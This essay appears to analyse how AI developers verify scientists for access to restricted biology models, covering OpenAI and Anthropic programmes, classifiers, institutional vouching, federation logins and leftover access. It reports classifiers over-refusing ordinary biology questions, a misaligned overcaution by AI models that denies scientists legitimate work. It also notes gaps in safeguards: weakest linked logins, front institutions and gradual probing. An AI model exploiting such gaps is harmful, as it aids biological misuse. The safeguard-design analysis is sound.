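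The first argument against a nationality attribute is that it would change how universities do research. Export rules exempt "fundamental research", meaning work that researchers intend to publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Universities can therefore run most projects without sorting staff by nationality. If a restricted model became a normal laboratory tool, the attribute would bring that sorting into everyday work, and Ana Ruiz might have to ask a colleague to run her analysis. The colleague could then show her the results, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

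Excluding foreign scientists can also harm security. Rozenshtein observes that a ban covering Anthropic's foreign employees could keep out some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Within hours of the order, the critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories for China, as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the think tank CSIS, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues that earlier strict controls on products such as satellites and encryption pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too.

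Discrimination law is a further obstacle. In its guidance, BIS addresses the complaint that equal employment rules prevent employers from asking staff about citizenship. It responds that employers usually get this information from CVs and background checks, and that export rules don't regulate employment. Universities must therefore work out for themselves what they may ask and what they may do with the answer. American universities that take federal money also may not discriminate by national origin. Citizenship is legally distinct from national origin, but a rule against Chinese citizens would fall almost entirely on people of Chinese origin, and a university that enforced one could expect complaints.

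Nationality is also poor evidence of what someone intends to do with a biology model. An American can plan an attack, and a foreign intelligence service can pay an American for his password. Checking nationality makes sense when the law requires it, but it adds little to a developer's own judgement of a scientist.

The security case is a reason to keep the information somewhere, but not in the university login, where thousands of services might start requesting it. A developer could offer users a voluntary document check and store only the result, the date and the legal definition it used. Everyone would have the same access in normal times. If another order came, users who had shown that it did not apply to them could keep working, and the developer would have to suspend only the rest.

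## How OpenAI and Anthropic vet biologists now

OpenAI and Anthropic both open their less restricted biology models mainly to organisations. A university or company applies, describes its research and takes responsibility for the people who will use the model, so a virologist with excellent credentials may not get access if her university won't apply. OpenAI's published requirements include evidence of who the applicant is and where she works, but they don't list federation logins, ORCID iDs or GA4GH visas as ways to provide it.

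### What a biologist gets without vetting

A biologist who hasn't been vetted can use Claude Fable but not Claude Mythos, the less restricted version. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for biology requests that could help someone do harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request, Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, answers it instead.

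When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers flagged almost every biology question. An update on 7 August cut rerouted requests by about 85%, largely by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research.

Anthropic's reason is that these fields are dual-use, meaning the same work can help or harm people. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't determine from a request to isolate those components whether the user is developing a medicine, so Anthropic also needs information about the user.

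### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the application. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for the organisation or the proposed users. The research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, before or after approval. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching.

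The applicant also signs contract terms on the organisation's behalf. These include a set of promises about insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it:

- The organisation has misconduct policies and a way to report problems, such as an anonymous channel.
- It has basic controls on its own staff. OpenAI's examples are regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles and, where appropriate, background checks.
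- A named person is responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing access to the programme.
- The organisation will tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access, misuse or a breach of the terms.

If someone uses the organisation's access credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, including reasonable legal fees. Only government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt. If a postdoc pastes an access key into a shared script and a stranger misuses it, her university could therefore have to pay.

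OpenAI's requirements can be set against the six questions that a developer might ask about a scientific user.

| Question | What OpenAI's biology programme requires |
|---|---|
| Is this a real, identified person? | Verifiable identity for the person who applies |
| Is it the same person as last time? | Prompt notice of unauthorised access |
| Does she belong to the institution today? | Verifiable affiliation at application, and notice if information on the form changes |
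| Does she work in a relevant field? | A biology purpose that fits the institution's mission |
| Does nationality or a sanctions list bar her? | No separate check in the biology terms, though OpenAI's general services agreement also applies |
| Is there an approved project, and who answers for it? | A described use, an authorised signatory and a named lead |

The programme is strongest on the last question, which a campus login leaves unanswered, but weaker on individual users. The institution's mission may include virology even if a particular user is an accountant, and OpenAI depends on the institution to give access to the right people. If Ana Ruiz leaves, the university has to catch it in its access review, unless she is the person named on the form.

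Many of these answers are self-reported, like the security declarations universities make in InCommon. The contract gives the answers more force, because false or outdated information is a material breach and OpenAI can end access without a refund. But a careless university could claim to meet every requirement without ever reviewing its list of users, and OpenAI might find out only after an incident.

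OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions request an application through their account representative, so a small university without one would have trouble applying. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, its biosafety and security controls, and how it plans to use the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block requests associated with weapons.

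### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The first participants had enrolled by late August. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development in the life sciences, while the safeguards for other subjects, such as breaking into computer networks, stay in place.

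When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more users in the US and abroad. The government's role matters more after the June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, because a university in Munich may meet every scientific requirement and still have to wait for US government approval.

Life scientists can now apply to the programme for access to the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to "vetted organizations" and says that, by default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor them for safety. Anthropic can then look for worrying patterns across several sessions, which it can't do when it vets an applicant. But a laboratory's prompts may contain unpublished results, and some companies forbid suppliers to keep such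 data at all.

Anthropic plans a different system for these customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Prompts and answers will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring will still run on them. If a conversation needs human review, Anthropic says the customer will do it by default. Until the system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement against data storage can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't mention the same exception for biologists.

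A university that used this system would review its own scientists' suspicious conversations. It would know their work far better than Anthropic's staff do, but it might be slow to report a well-known professor.

### Passports and selfies in the cybersecurity programme

Anthropic also vets people who need its models for computer security, and individuals can apply for this access without an employer. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October. The public models block most security work for the same reason they block virology: a method for finding flaws to fix also helps attackers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions.

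| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

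An individual shows a physical government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, and may ask the applicant to take a live selfie with a phone. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number.

Commercial proofing companies sell this kind of document check, and it would work for many scientists who have no university login. A driving licence and a selfie alone would fall short of NIST's IAL2, although a passport with a verified chip could meet it. Anthropic asks for the document but doesn't promise a particular NIST level.

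At the Red Team level, Anthropic also asks organisations for professional evidence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm that lacks both must provide a business registration at least a year old, two testers with suitable certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic wants links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

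Biology has a close equivalent in ORCID records, if publishers added the papers. But ORCID, federation logins and GA4GH visas don't appear in Anthropic's instructions for security researchers. A reviewer at either company may still look up an applicant's papers or ORCID record, but applicants can't rely on this.

The programme also addresses the sharing of access keys, which university logins don't prevent. Organisations at the Defense level must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys at all. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a laboratory's software would prove where it is running and receive a short-lived credential instead of a permanent key. A credential copied into a colleague's script would soon stop working. Applying the same rule to biologists would reduce casual sharing more than a stricter passport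 check would.

### One verified professor and her laboratory

Anthropic uses a much lighter check for its discounted Claude Team plan for scientists. The terms of the offer, *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), require one verified principal investigator, the head of a laboratory or research group, who can then add postdocs, graduate students and other researchers. Each laboratory can have only one plan, with between 1 and 25 seats.

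The investigator must work at an accredited university or a non-profit research institute. For-profit companies, contract research organisations and industrial laboratories can't join, so a vaccine company's scientists pay the regular price. According to Anthropic's sign-up page for laboratories, *Claude Team plan for scientists*, applicants confirm their institutional affiliation and briefly describe their research. Anthropic reviews most applications within five to seven business days.

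Anthropic's procedure resembles NIH's but has no signing official or committee, and the investigator alone decides who belongs to her laboratory. The terms penalise people who add ineligible users to get discounted seats, but set no deadline for removing someone who has left. Anthropic can withdraw the discount if nobody in the laboratory uses the plan for 90 days. This frees seats for active researchers but would not catch a former postdoc who still logs in every week.

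These checks are reasonable for a discount, where a mistake costs Anthropic the price of a subscription, but passing them does not lift the restrictions on biology. When the plan started on 27 August, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would still have to use its Opus models for professional research. A virologist with a verified seat through her laboratory may therefore get the same refusal from Fable as any other customer.

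The plan also includes single sign-on, but as with a campus contract, the university login only gives the user access to a paid account. Anthropic doesn't describe the login as evidence that the user is a scientist.

Individual researchers can also apply for Anthropic's AI for Science credits, which pay for use of its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reports that applicants must pass a biosecurity review and that the programme excludes people from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic now offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. It can evidently assess individual researchers and their projects, but successful applicants receive credits rather than access to a less restricted model.

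### Biohub's form

Some developers restrict parts of a biology tool instead of the whole model. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, runs a platform of models and tools for biologists. In its *Request for Research Access*, Biohub asks scientists to apply if they want to work with restricted keywords or sequences. Most people can presumably use the platform freely until they enter, say, the name or genetic sequence of a dangerous virus.

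Biohub describes the form as short and says that a review may take up to 30 days, while Anthropic aims to answer security researchers within two days. Only people who need the restricted material have to wait for Biohub's review, so Biohub doesn't have to vet a plant biologist who will never ask for it. A list of keywords or sequences can miss a dangerous design that resembles nothing on the list, so this method works better for known pathogens than for new ones.

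### A virologist in Taiwan

Vetting by organisation leaves out scientists who pay for AI themselves. Several complained on OpenAI's community forum, in a thread titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. One, a virologist in Taiwan, uses a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's model refused to answer the virologist's questions and suggested Trusted Access. The help centre's chatbot then advised setting up an organisational workspace and applying, which the virologist couldn't do.

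One of the blocked questions was whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus, a common type of virus, replicates in it. The virologist suspects that the words "virus" and "replication" triggered the refusal. OpenAI's filter may be more complicated than that, but it is hard to see how this question alone would help anyone build a weapon.

The virologist suggests that OpenAI could accept a university web page, an institutional identity card or a work email address instead. Carter and Butchello accept similar evidence for lower-risk tools, and OpenAI could check it cheaply. But neither this evidence nor a digital credential would solve the virologist's problem under the present rules, because OpenAI also asks for an organisation to sign the contract, which includes a promise to pay OpenAI's legal costs.

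The virologist's university could apply without already being an OpenAI customer. The form accepts applicants without an organisation number, and OpenAI's standard services agreement covers those without a signed contract. Someone with authority at the university would still have to accept the insider-risk duties and the indemnity, and a university with only one interested virologist may decide that the legal review isn't worth the effort.

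Other people in the thread describe similar difficulties. A researcher concerned about Brazil argues that the restrictions add to existing shortages of computing power, specialised software and laboratory supplies. Someone who wanted help proofreading a finished manuscript says registering didn't help because they were an individual researcher. A doctoral student in the United States has already given OpenAI an identity document, but still can't apply alone for Trusted Access. The student's department pays for the personal account, but the institution has not applied.

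The student proposes checking individuals every year through some combination of a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, an automatic publication search and a questionnaire. Most of this evidence already exists in university records, ORCID and funders' databases. The student admits that the background check would be the hardest part for foreign scientists.

Forum posts can't show how many researchers have these problems, and nobody in the thread proves their identity. People whose applications went smoothly have little reason to post. But the complaint about individual access is consistent with OpenAI's terms, which treat the organisation as the customer.

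### Why the companies prefer organisations

Neither company directly explains why it puts organisations first, but their documents suggest several reasons. OpenAI says that its requirements help it recognise "credible, well-governed life-sciences users". It can ask a university about its biosafety office, personnel department and rules, but a postdoc with a personal subscription has none of these to show, even if she works at that university.

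Another reason is that a request is hard to judge from its text. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the limits of tools that predict what a biological design will do. It argues for checking whether the user is trustworthy, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules, and for having institutions vouch for their researchers. When a user belongs to an organisation, the developer can ask the organisation about them.

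Responsibility after an incident probably matters too, because a university can suspend an employee, preserve records and pay a claim. It also has a reputation and a large contract to lose, whereas an individual who loses one account can try to open another. One agreement may cover dozens of researchers, so the developer doesn't have to check each of them.

The cybersecurity programme weakens the argument that a developer can't vet people one at a time. Anthropic gives individuals a Mythos model for defensive security work after checking their identity and intended use. It seems to have announced no comparable route for biologists working alone. Security research's long tradition of independent bug hunters may partly explain the difference. Another likely reason is the possible harm, since Anthropic says that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to keep individuals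 away from the riskiest abilities, but a weak reason to refuse a virologist's question about acidity in infected cells.

An organisation's reputation is also weak evidence about each person inside it. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme can employ qualified scientists at a real institute, with a website and a business registration number. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Checking their employment more carefully might only have confirmed that they were scientists. To catch people like them, a developer has to keep monitoring what users do after giving them access.

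## Combining the credentials in one access check

A university can sign a developer's contract without reviewing what each scientist wants to do with the model. In *Know Your Scientist*, Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton propose that research institutions review each scientist's request and vouch for the person making it. Their proposal also includes screening the model's output and monitoring each user over time, but it relies on the institution to decide who gets access.

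### How institutional vouching would work

1. The researcher applies to her own institution instead of the developer.
2. The institution confirms her identity and role, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate, and checks that she is not on a government exclusion list.
3. If it approves, it vouches for her to the developer.
4. The developer opens the model if the institution is on its list of trusted institutions.

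Universities, government laboratories, research hospitals and companies' research divisions can all vouch for people. Each developer writes its own list of trusted institutions. In choosing them, it might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a clean record. It might require little of this for a small protein model, but open a model that designs whole genomes only to institutions that have shown they can supervise such work.

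An institution can also sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars and independent researchers. The sponsor submits the request, vets the person and the project, and takes responsibility for continuing to oversee both. If the outsider misuses the model, the sponsor's standing suffers.

The exclusion lists are meant to be objective. They include the Treasury's sanctions list, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List. Developers would also refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

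A user who lies about her work or gets around the safeguards loses access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for such people can lose access for everyone who works there. Feldman and colleagues want developers to share a registry of people and institutions they have removed, because a banned user could otherwise move to a competitor.

To use the registry, developers would have to recognise a banned person under a new login. A university identifier isn't enough, because it changes when the person changes jobs and may differ between services. The registry would therefore need verified identities, as well as a way to correct mistakes. The proposal leaves appeals to each developer, which seems inadequate because one wrong entry could shut a scientist out of every major model.

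### Whether universities already have what this needs

Feldman and colleagues argue that developers could start immediately, because institutions already vet their researchers through hiring, training and biosafety review. Universities have people who could judge a request, and many have a login that developers can accept, but logging in doesn't involve those people. When Ana Ruiz logs in through her university, the developer learns that she belongs there, but nobody at the university has reviewed her request.

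Software developers have run into the same gap. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a working system that screens biological designs and varies access by risk and by the user's legitimacy. For checking legitimacy, the system provides only an interface to an outside credential service, "an integration point rather than a deployed authority".

A university can also take a long time to review a request. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes trying to get a US university to clear a 25-seat workspace on Anthropic's plan for scientists. The university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She contacted the department, limited the proposed use to public and other non-restricted information, and got an automatic ticket. Nobody had replied after 18 days, or by the time she published.

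This is one case, told by the person who was waiting, and she was asking about ordinary data rules, not pathogens. The University of Maryland publishes how to get different kinds of Claude account, so some universities can evidently handle the routine question. But an office that can't answer that question in 18 days will probably not do better with a request to switch off a model's virology safeguards.

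Vouching also requires somebody to accept responsibility. Lavinda compared ten public programmes that give researchers access to AI or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible, but five to seven did not state who was liable for how people used the access. The count is a range because two AI-assisted readings gave different results.

Better precedents exist outside AI, but they require more than a login. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes trusted research environments, which are protected systems where approved people analyse sensitive data. Access requires approval of both the researcher and her institution through a signed agreement that limits the work to projects in the public interest.

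Feldman and colleagues cite the US programme for select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register and name a responsible official, and each institution decides who may handle the material. But the programme is backed by federal law, and the Justice Department also assesses individuals. Voluntary vouching would lack both the legal backing and the federal assessment. Federal agencies could make such vetting a condition of research grants, as the proposal suggests, though NIH's long effort to get identity proofing from universities suggests this could be slow.

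### What vouching can't stop, and whom it leaves out

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that vouching does nothing about models that anyone can download. They also note that a well-resourced state can set up a front institution, and that a scientist with a real post can do honest work while slowly testing what the model will give her. Nobody has yet worked out how sensitive the monitoring should be. They see the main benefits as deterring lone actors and making misuse traceable.

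Carter and Butchello report several replies to their interviewees' worry that such checks favour established institutions. Developers can keep the criteria flexible, and one participant wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user. Hosting a model can also widen access, because scientists who query it through an API don't need powerful computers or the skill to run it themselves. This helps poorly funded laboratories once they have passed the check.

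Sponsorship is a weaker reply than it looks, because a university that sponsors an outsider takes on work and risk for little return, and may refuse a good researcher just because it is busy. *Know Your Scientist* would still treat the refusal as a sign of possible risk. A scientist who was refused for lack of contacts at a trusted institution would then look more suspicious than one who had never asked.

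Feldman and colleagues also reply that people who have no institutional affiliation and do no cutting-edge research have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. This argument is persuasive for those tools but much less so for a medium-risk model.

Carter and Butchello make a more promising suggestion, that a platform could rely on a shared funder or an existing collaboration to establish who its users are. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a broad access platform for its own biological AI tools. A funder like this may know more about a virologist in Kano and her project than a platform could learn from any login system.

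### How a broker joins different credentials

A developer that accepts university logins, ORCID and a few other credentials must handle several formats, unless a broker translates them into one. CILogon, a non-profit service at the University of Illinois, has done this for research projects since 2010. *Supporting Research Collaborations* (Koranda, 2026) reports that it has more than 60,000 active users from over 800 organisations.

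CILogon accepts logins from over 5,000 identity providers in InCommon and eduGAIN, and from Google, GitHub, Microsoft and ORCID. It translates each login into a token, a short signed message in a newer web standard. The token always contains an identifier for the user. According to CILogon's technical guide, it can also show which identity provider she used, her affiliation, and whether she used a second factor.

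The common format can hide large differences between logins. CILogon's operators know of no assurance standard that Google, GitHub, Microsoft or ORCID supports, so a token based on one of those logins is not evidence of identity proofing. Universities also send different facts for different people, and the token omits any fact the university doesn't send. A developer has to check what each token contains and decide how to handle missing facts.

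CILogon doesn't ask universities for a particular kind of login, because such requests cause errors at many of them. A developer that uses CILogon therefore couldn't ask for the phishing-resistant grade, which a university sends only on request. Using a broker also may not exempt the developer from the rules on attribute release. Universities send names and affiliations to CILogon because it is a research service, and they might object if CILogon passed that information to a company selling subscriptions.

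The broker needs scrutiny because every service behind it depends on the information it passes on. AARC (2026), a European collaboration on research logins, points out that identity providers and services have many common standards, but brokers had none. It wrote a guideline on operating brokers securely to fill this gap. Some AI services still rely on one broker because it is simpler. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a European platform for scientific AI that sends all logins through a single broker and offers several levels of access, from a short demonstration to full use.

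#### The Open Science Grid

The Open Science Grid could not join InCommon itself, so it uses CILogon as an intermediary. The grid has more than 400 active members, and InCommon reports that most log in through their universities.

The broker handles the logins, while volunteer administrators around the world approve people for the resources they manage, check them again later and remove those who leave. An AI developer would need people to do the same job. Volunteers who know the projects can do it well for 400 members, but a developer with 40,000 applicants would have to pay staff who don't know any of the applicants.

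#### ACCESS's identity provider

Some federation logins don't come from a university. ACCESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that gives researchers time on advanced computers, runs its own identity provider. This is especially useful to people whose institutions don't offer a login. They can use their ACCESS accounts, with a second factor, to sign in to other services in InCommon.

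According to ACCESS, the login releases a name, identifiers and an assurance code, but not an affiliation. A developer that treated every InCommon login as proof of a university post would therefore be wrong about these users. It should require an affiliation from a recognised institution, and use an ACCESS login only to identify a returning user. This still helps an independent researcher, who would otherwise have to sign in with a Google account.

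### Account linking and its weakest login

NIST's *Glossary* defines account linking as attaching several outside identities to one account at a service. Ana Ruiz could attach her university login, ORCID iD and Google account to one account with the developer, and use any of them to reach the same projects. EGI's *Linking Identities*, a guide for users of a European computing network, presents this as a convenience because she can still get to her work another way if her university account expires.

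This convenience is a serious weakness for a restricted model. According to Internet2's community wiki, the service may never be notified that a user's affiliation has ended, because she just stops using that login. The service then leaves her permissions in place.

If the developer accepts all of a user's logins equally, an attacker can also choose the weakest one. Suppose Ana has proved her identity with a passport and protects her university login with a hardware key, but her Google account has an old password that she also uses elsewhere. Someone who steals that password can reach the same model through her account.

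Vaghetti, Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for the evaluation and combination of the assurance of external identities*, give rules for combining linked logins:

- The account counts as belonging to one unique person only if every linked login carries that promise. One login without it spoils the result, which stops people from attaching a shared account.
- The strength of identity proofing is that of the login used today.
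- The strength of authentication also follows the login used today. Two weak logins never add up to a strong one.

Under these rules, Ana's passport check doesn't count when she logs in through Google. Globus, which provides logins for research data services, lets a service enforce this by requiring the user to have logged in with a particular identity within a set time. A thief who has only Ana's Google password then can't get into resources that require a stronger login.

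A developer can go further and use one credential to check a researcher's publications and another to control access to the model. Ana signs in to ORCID once to show which papers are hers, but she must use her university login every time she opens the model.

### One check for a hosted medium-risk model

This design is illustrative and untested. It is for a hosted model at NTI's medium level, where Carter and Butchello ask only for an email or phone check and a link to a legitimate institution. The design is stricter because email addresses are weak evidence of a scientific post, and because a ban has little effect unless the developer can recognise the person later. The drawback is that honest users give up the pseudonym that would otherwise be enough at this level.

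1. **Federation login.** The applicant logs in through her institution with a second factor. The login must show that she is faculty, staff, an employee, a student or a member. "Affiliate" or "alum" alone isn't enough. She repeats this login at a fixed interval for as long as she uses the model.
2. **Proofed identity.** If her university sends the REFEDS "high" code, the developer accepts it. Otherwise she goes once to a commercial proofing service that meets IAL2. The developer checks her name against exclusion lists and keeps the result, not a copy of her passport.
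3. **A sign of scientific work.** She signs in to ORCID. The developer looks for trust markers, for example three papers in relevant journals that publishers added over more than a year, or one grant added by a funder. A student who has neither can ask a supervisor who has passed the check to vouch for her.
4. **Human review.** Anyone who can't complete the login or the ORCID step goes to a trained reviewer, who can accept other evidence. Everyone has to prove their identity.

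The login step is deliberately broad. It would admit an accountant or a Norwegian schoolchild, but a requirement such as three papers on viral proteins would probably exclude both.

The developer should compare the names from the three sources, since the applicant may have borrowed one of the accounts. If the names differ, a reviewer should look at the case before the developer refuses access, because the same person may well be Ana Ruiz at work and Ana María Ruiz García in her passport.

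Approval lasts a year and need not give access to everything. *BioTIER* recommends keeping content about select agents restricted even for verified researchers. If several developers wanted to share the result of the check, they could issue it as a GA4GH visa.

For access through software, the developer should issue API keys that expire when the user's next login is due. Otherwise, a key in an old script will keep working after its owner can no longer pass the check. AI agents are harder, because the REFEDS assurance codes apply only to natural persons, as the Australian Access Federation points out in its template policy for research collaborations. Globus' *ISS26*, a conference programme from April 2026, describes a login service that already supports software agents. For this model, the simplest rule is that an agent works under a named person's approval and loses access when that person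 does.

Under this design, the university doesn't review the project. A developer should add that review for a high-risk model. For a medium-risk model, it would mostly exclude people whose universities never respond.

### Four applicants

| Applicant | Institutional login | Proofed identity | Sign of scientific work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz, postdoc at a US university | Yes | Yes, through a proofing service | Seven papers and a grant | Admitted without review |
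| Protein engineer at a twelve-person vaccine start-up | No | Yes | Two old papers | Review, probably admitted |
| Virologist in Kano, at a university outside any federation | No | Yes, if she has a chip passport | Nine papers | Review, probably admitted |
| Independent researcher with no institution | No | Yes | Four papers, the latest from 2019 | Review, admitted with limits or refused |

The identity check is Ana's only significant delay. If her university can't send the "high" code and she has no Social Security number yet, she will need a proofing service that accepts her Spanish passport.

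The protein engineer has published nothing since his doctorate because his company keeps its results secret. A reviewer can look up the company's registration and research, then call its head of science on a number found independently. If the company runs its own login system, it could connect that system to CILogon as a paying subscriber. Few twelve-person firms would do this, so the developer may have to confirm the engineer's work email every month. A front company set up carefully enough could also pass this review.

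The virologist in Kano has a better publication record than Ana and fails the check only because her university has no federation login. The reviewer can send a code to her university address and call her head of department. A funder or a collaborator in Munich could also confirm her post. This might take a week, while Ana waits an hour. The developer can reduce the unfairness by keeping the contacts it has confirmed, so that the reviewer doesn't have to find them again for the next applicant from the same university.

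The independent researcher is the hardest case. Her passport makes her accountable and her papers show that she once had the skills, but neither shows what she is doing now. *Know Your Scientist* would deny her access unless an institution sponsored her. A developer could instead ask for a project description and references from two admitted scientists, then give her six months of access with a lower query limit. If she can't find two references, she should keep the ordinary model, although this will sometimes be unfair to a researcher who has done nothing wrong.

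The quickest applicant of all might be a well-published virologist with a permanent post and bad intentions, whom the design would admit without review.

### How long someone who has left can keep access

The facts in a university login, such as affiliation, are tied to that session and are not portable credentials, as *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) points out for eduGAIN. If Ana's post changes after she logs in, the developer does not find out until her next login.

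Suppose her university promises that its logins will reflect a change in its records within 31 days, and the developer requires a new login every 90 days. In the worst case:

- On day 0, the university records that she has left.
- On day 31, just before the update reaches the login system, she logs in once more and still appears as an employee.
- On day 121, the developer asks for another login. Her affiliation is gone, and the developer closes her account.

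The limit is the sum of the two delays:

longest access after the departure is recorded = delay in the affiliation data + time between logins

| Delay in affiliation data | New login required | Longest access |
|---|---|---|
| 31 days | Every 90 days | 121 days |
| 31 days | Every 30 days | 61 days |
| 31 days | Every week | 38 days |
| 31 days | Every day | 32 days |
| One working day | Every day | About 2 days, longer over a weekend |
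| No promise | At any interval | No firm limit |

Requiring a weekly login instead of one every 90 days cuts 83 days from the limit, and requiring a daily login cuts only six more. After that, only the university can shorten the delay much. A daily login may still be worth requiring, because single sign-on often makes it a brief redirect with no password.

Most people who leave aren't trying to exploit the delay. With a 90-day interval, someone who leaves at a random point in the cycle would lose access about 45 days later, on average.

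The real delay can be longer than the table shows, because the 31 days start only when the university updates its records. If the personnel office takes 20 days to enter Ana's departure, a 90-day interval would let her keep access to the model for 141 days after she left.

Three mistakes would remove the limit. The developer might check only that the login worked, not the affiliation, although a former employee's account may stay open for months. It might also let users log in through a linked Google account. Or it might rely on old information from the broker. CILogon never erases a stored attribute and replaces it only when the identity provider sends a new value. If the university stops sending Ana's affiliation instead of changing it, the old one could remain in the broker's database. The developer should therefore confirm with its broker that each affiliation comes from the current login.

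Without repeated logins, access might last until the approval expires. According to Lavinda, approval under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lasts 365 days, or about 182 days for high-risk access. A scientist who left her organisation soon after approval could keep access for most of that time if it forgot to remove her.

The virologist in Kano has no university login, so the developer can't recheck her affiliation by asking her to log in again. If her head of department confirms her post every six months, she could leave the day after a confirmation and keep access for almost half a year. The developer could ask every month instead, but a head of department with ten scientists using the model would then have to answer 120 requests a year.
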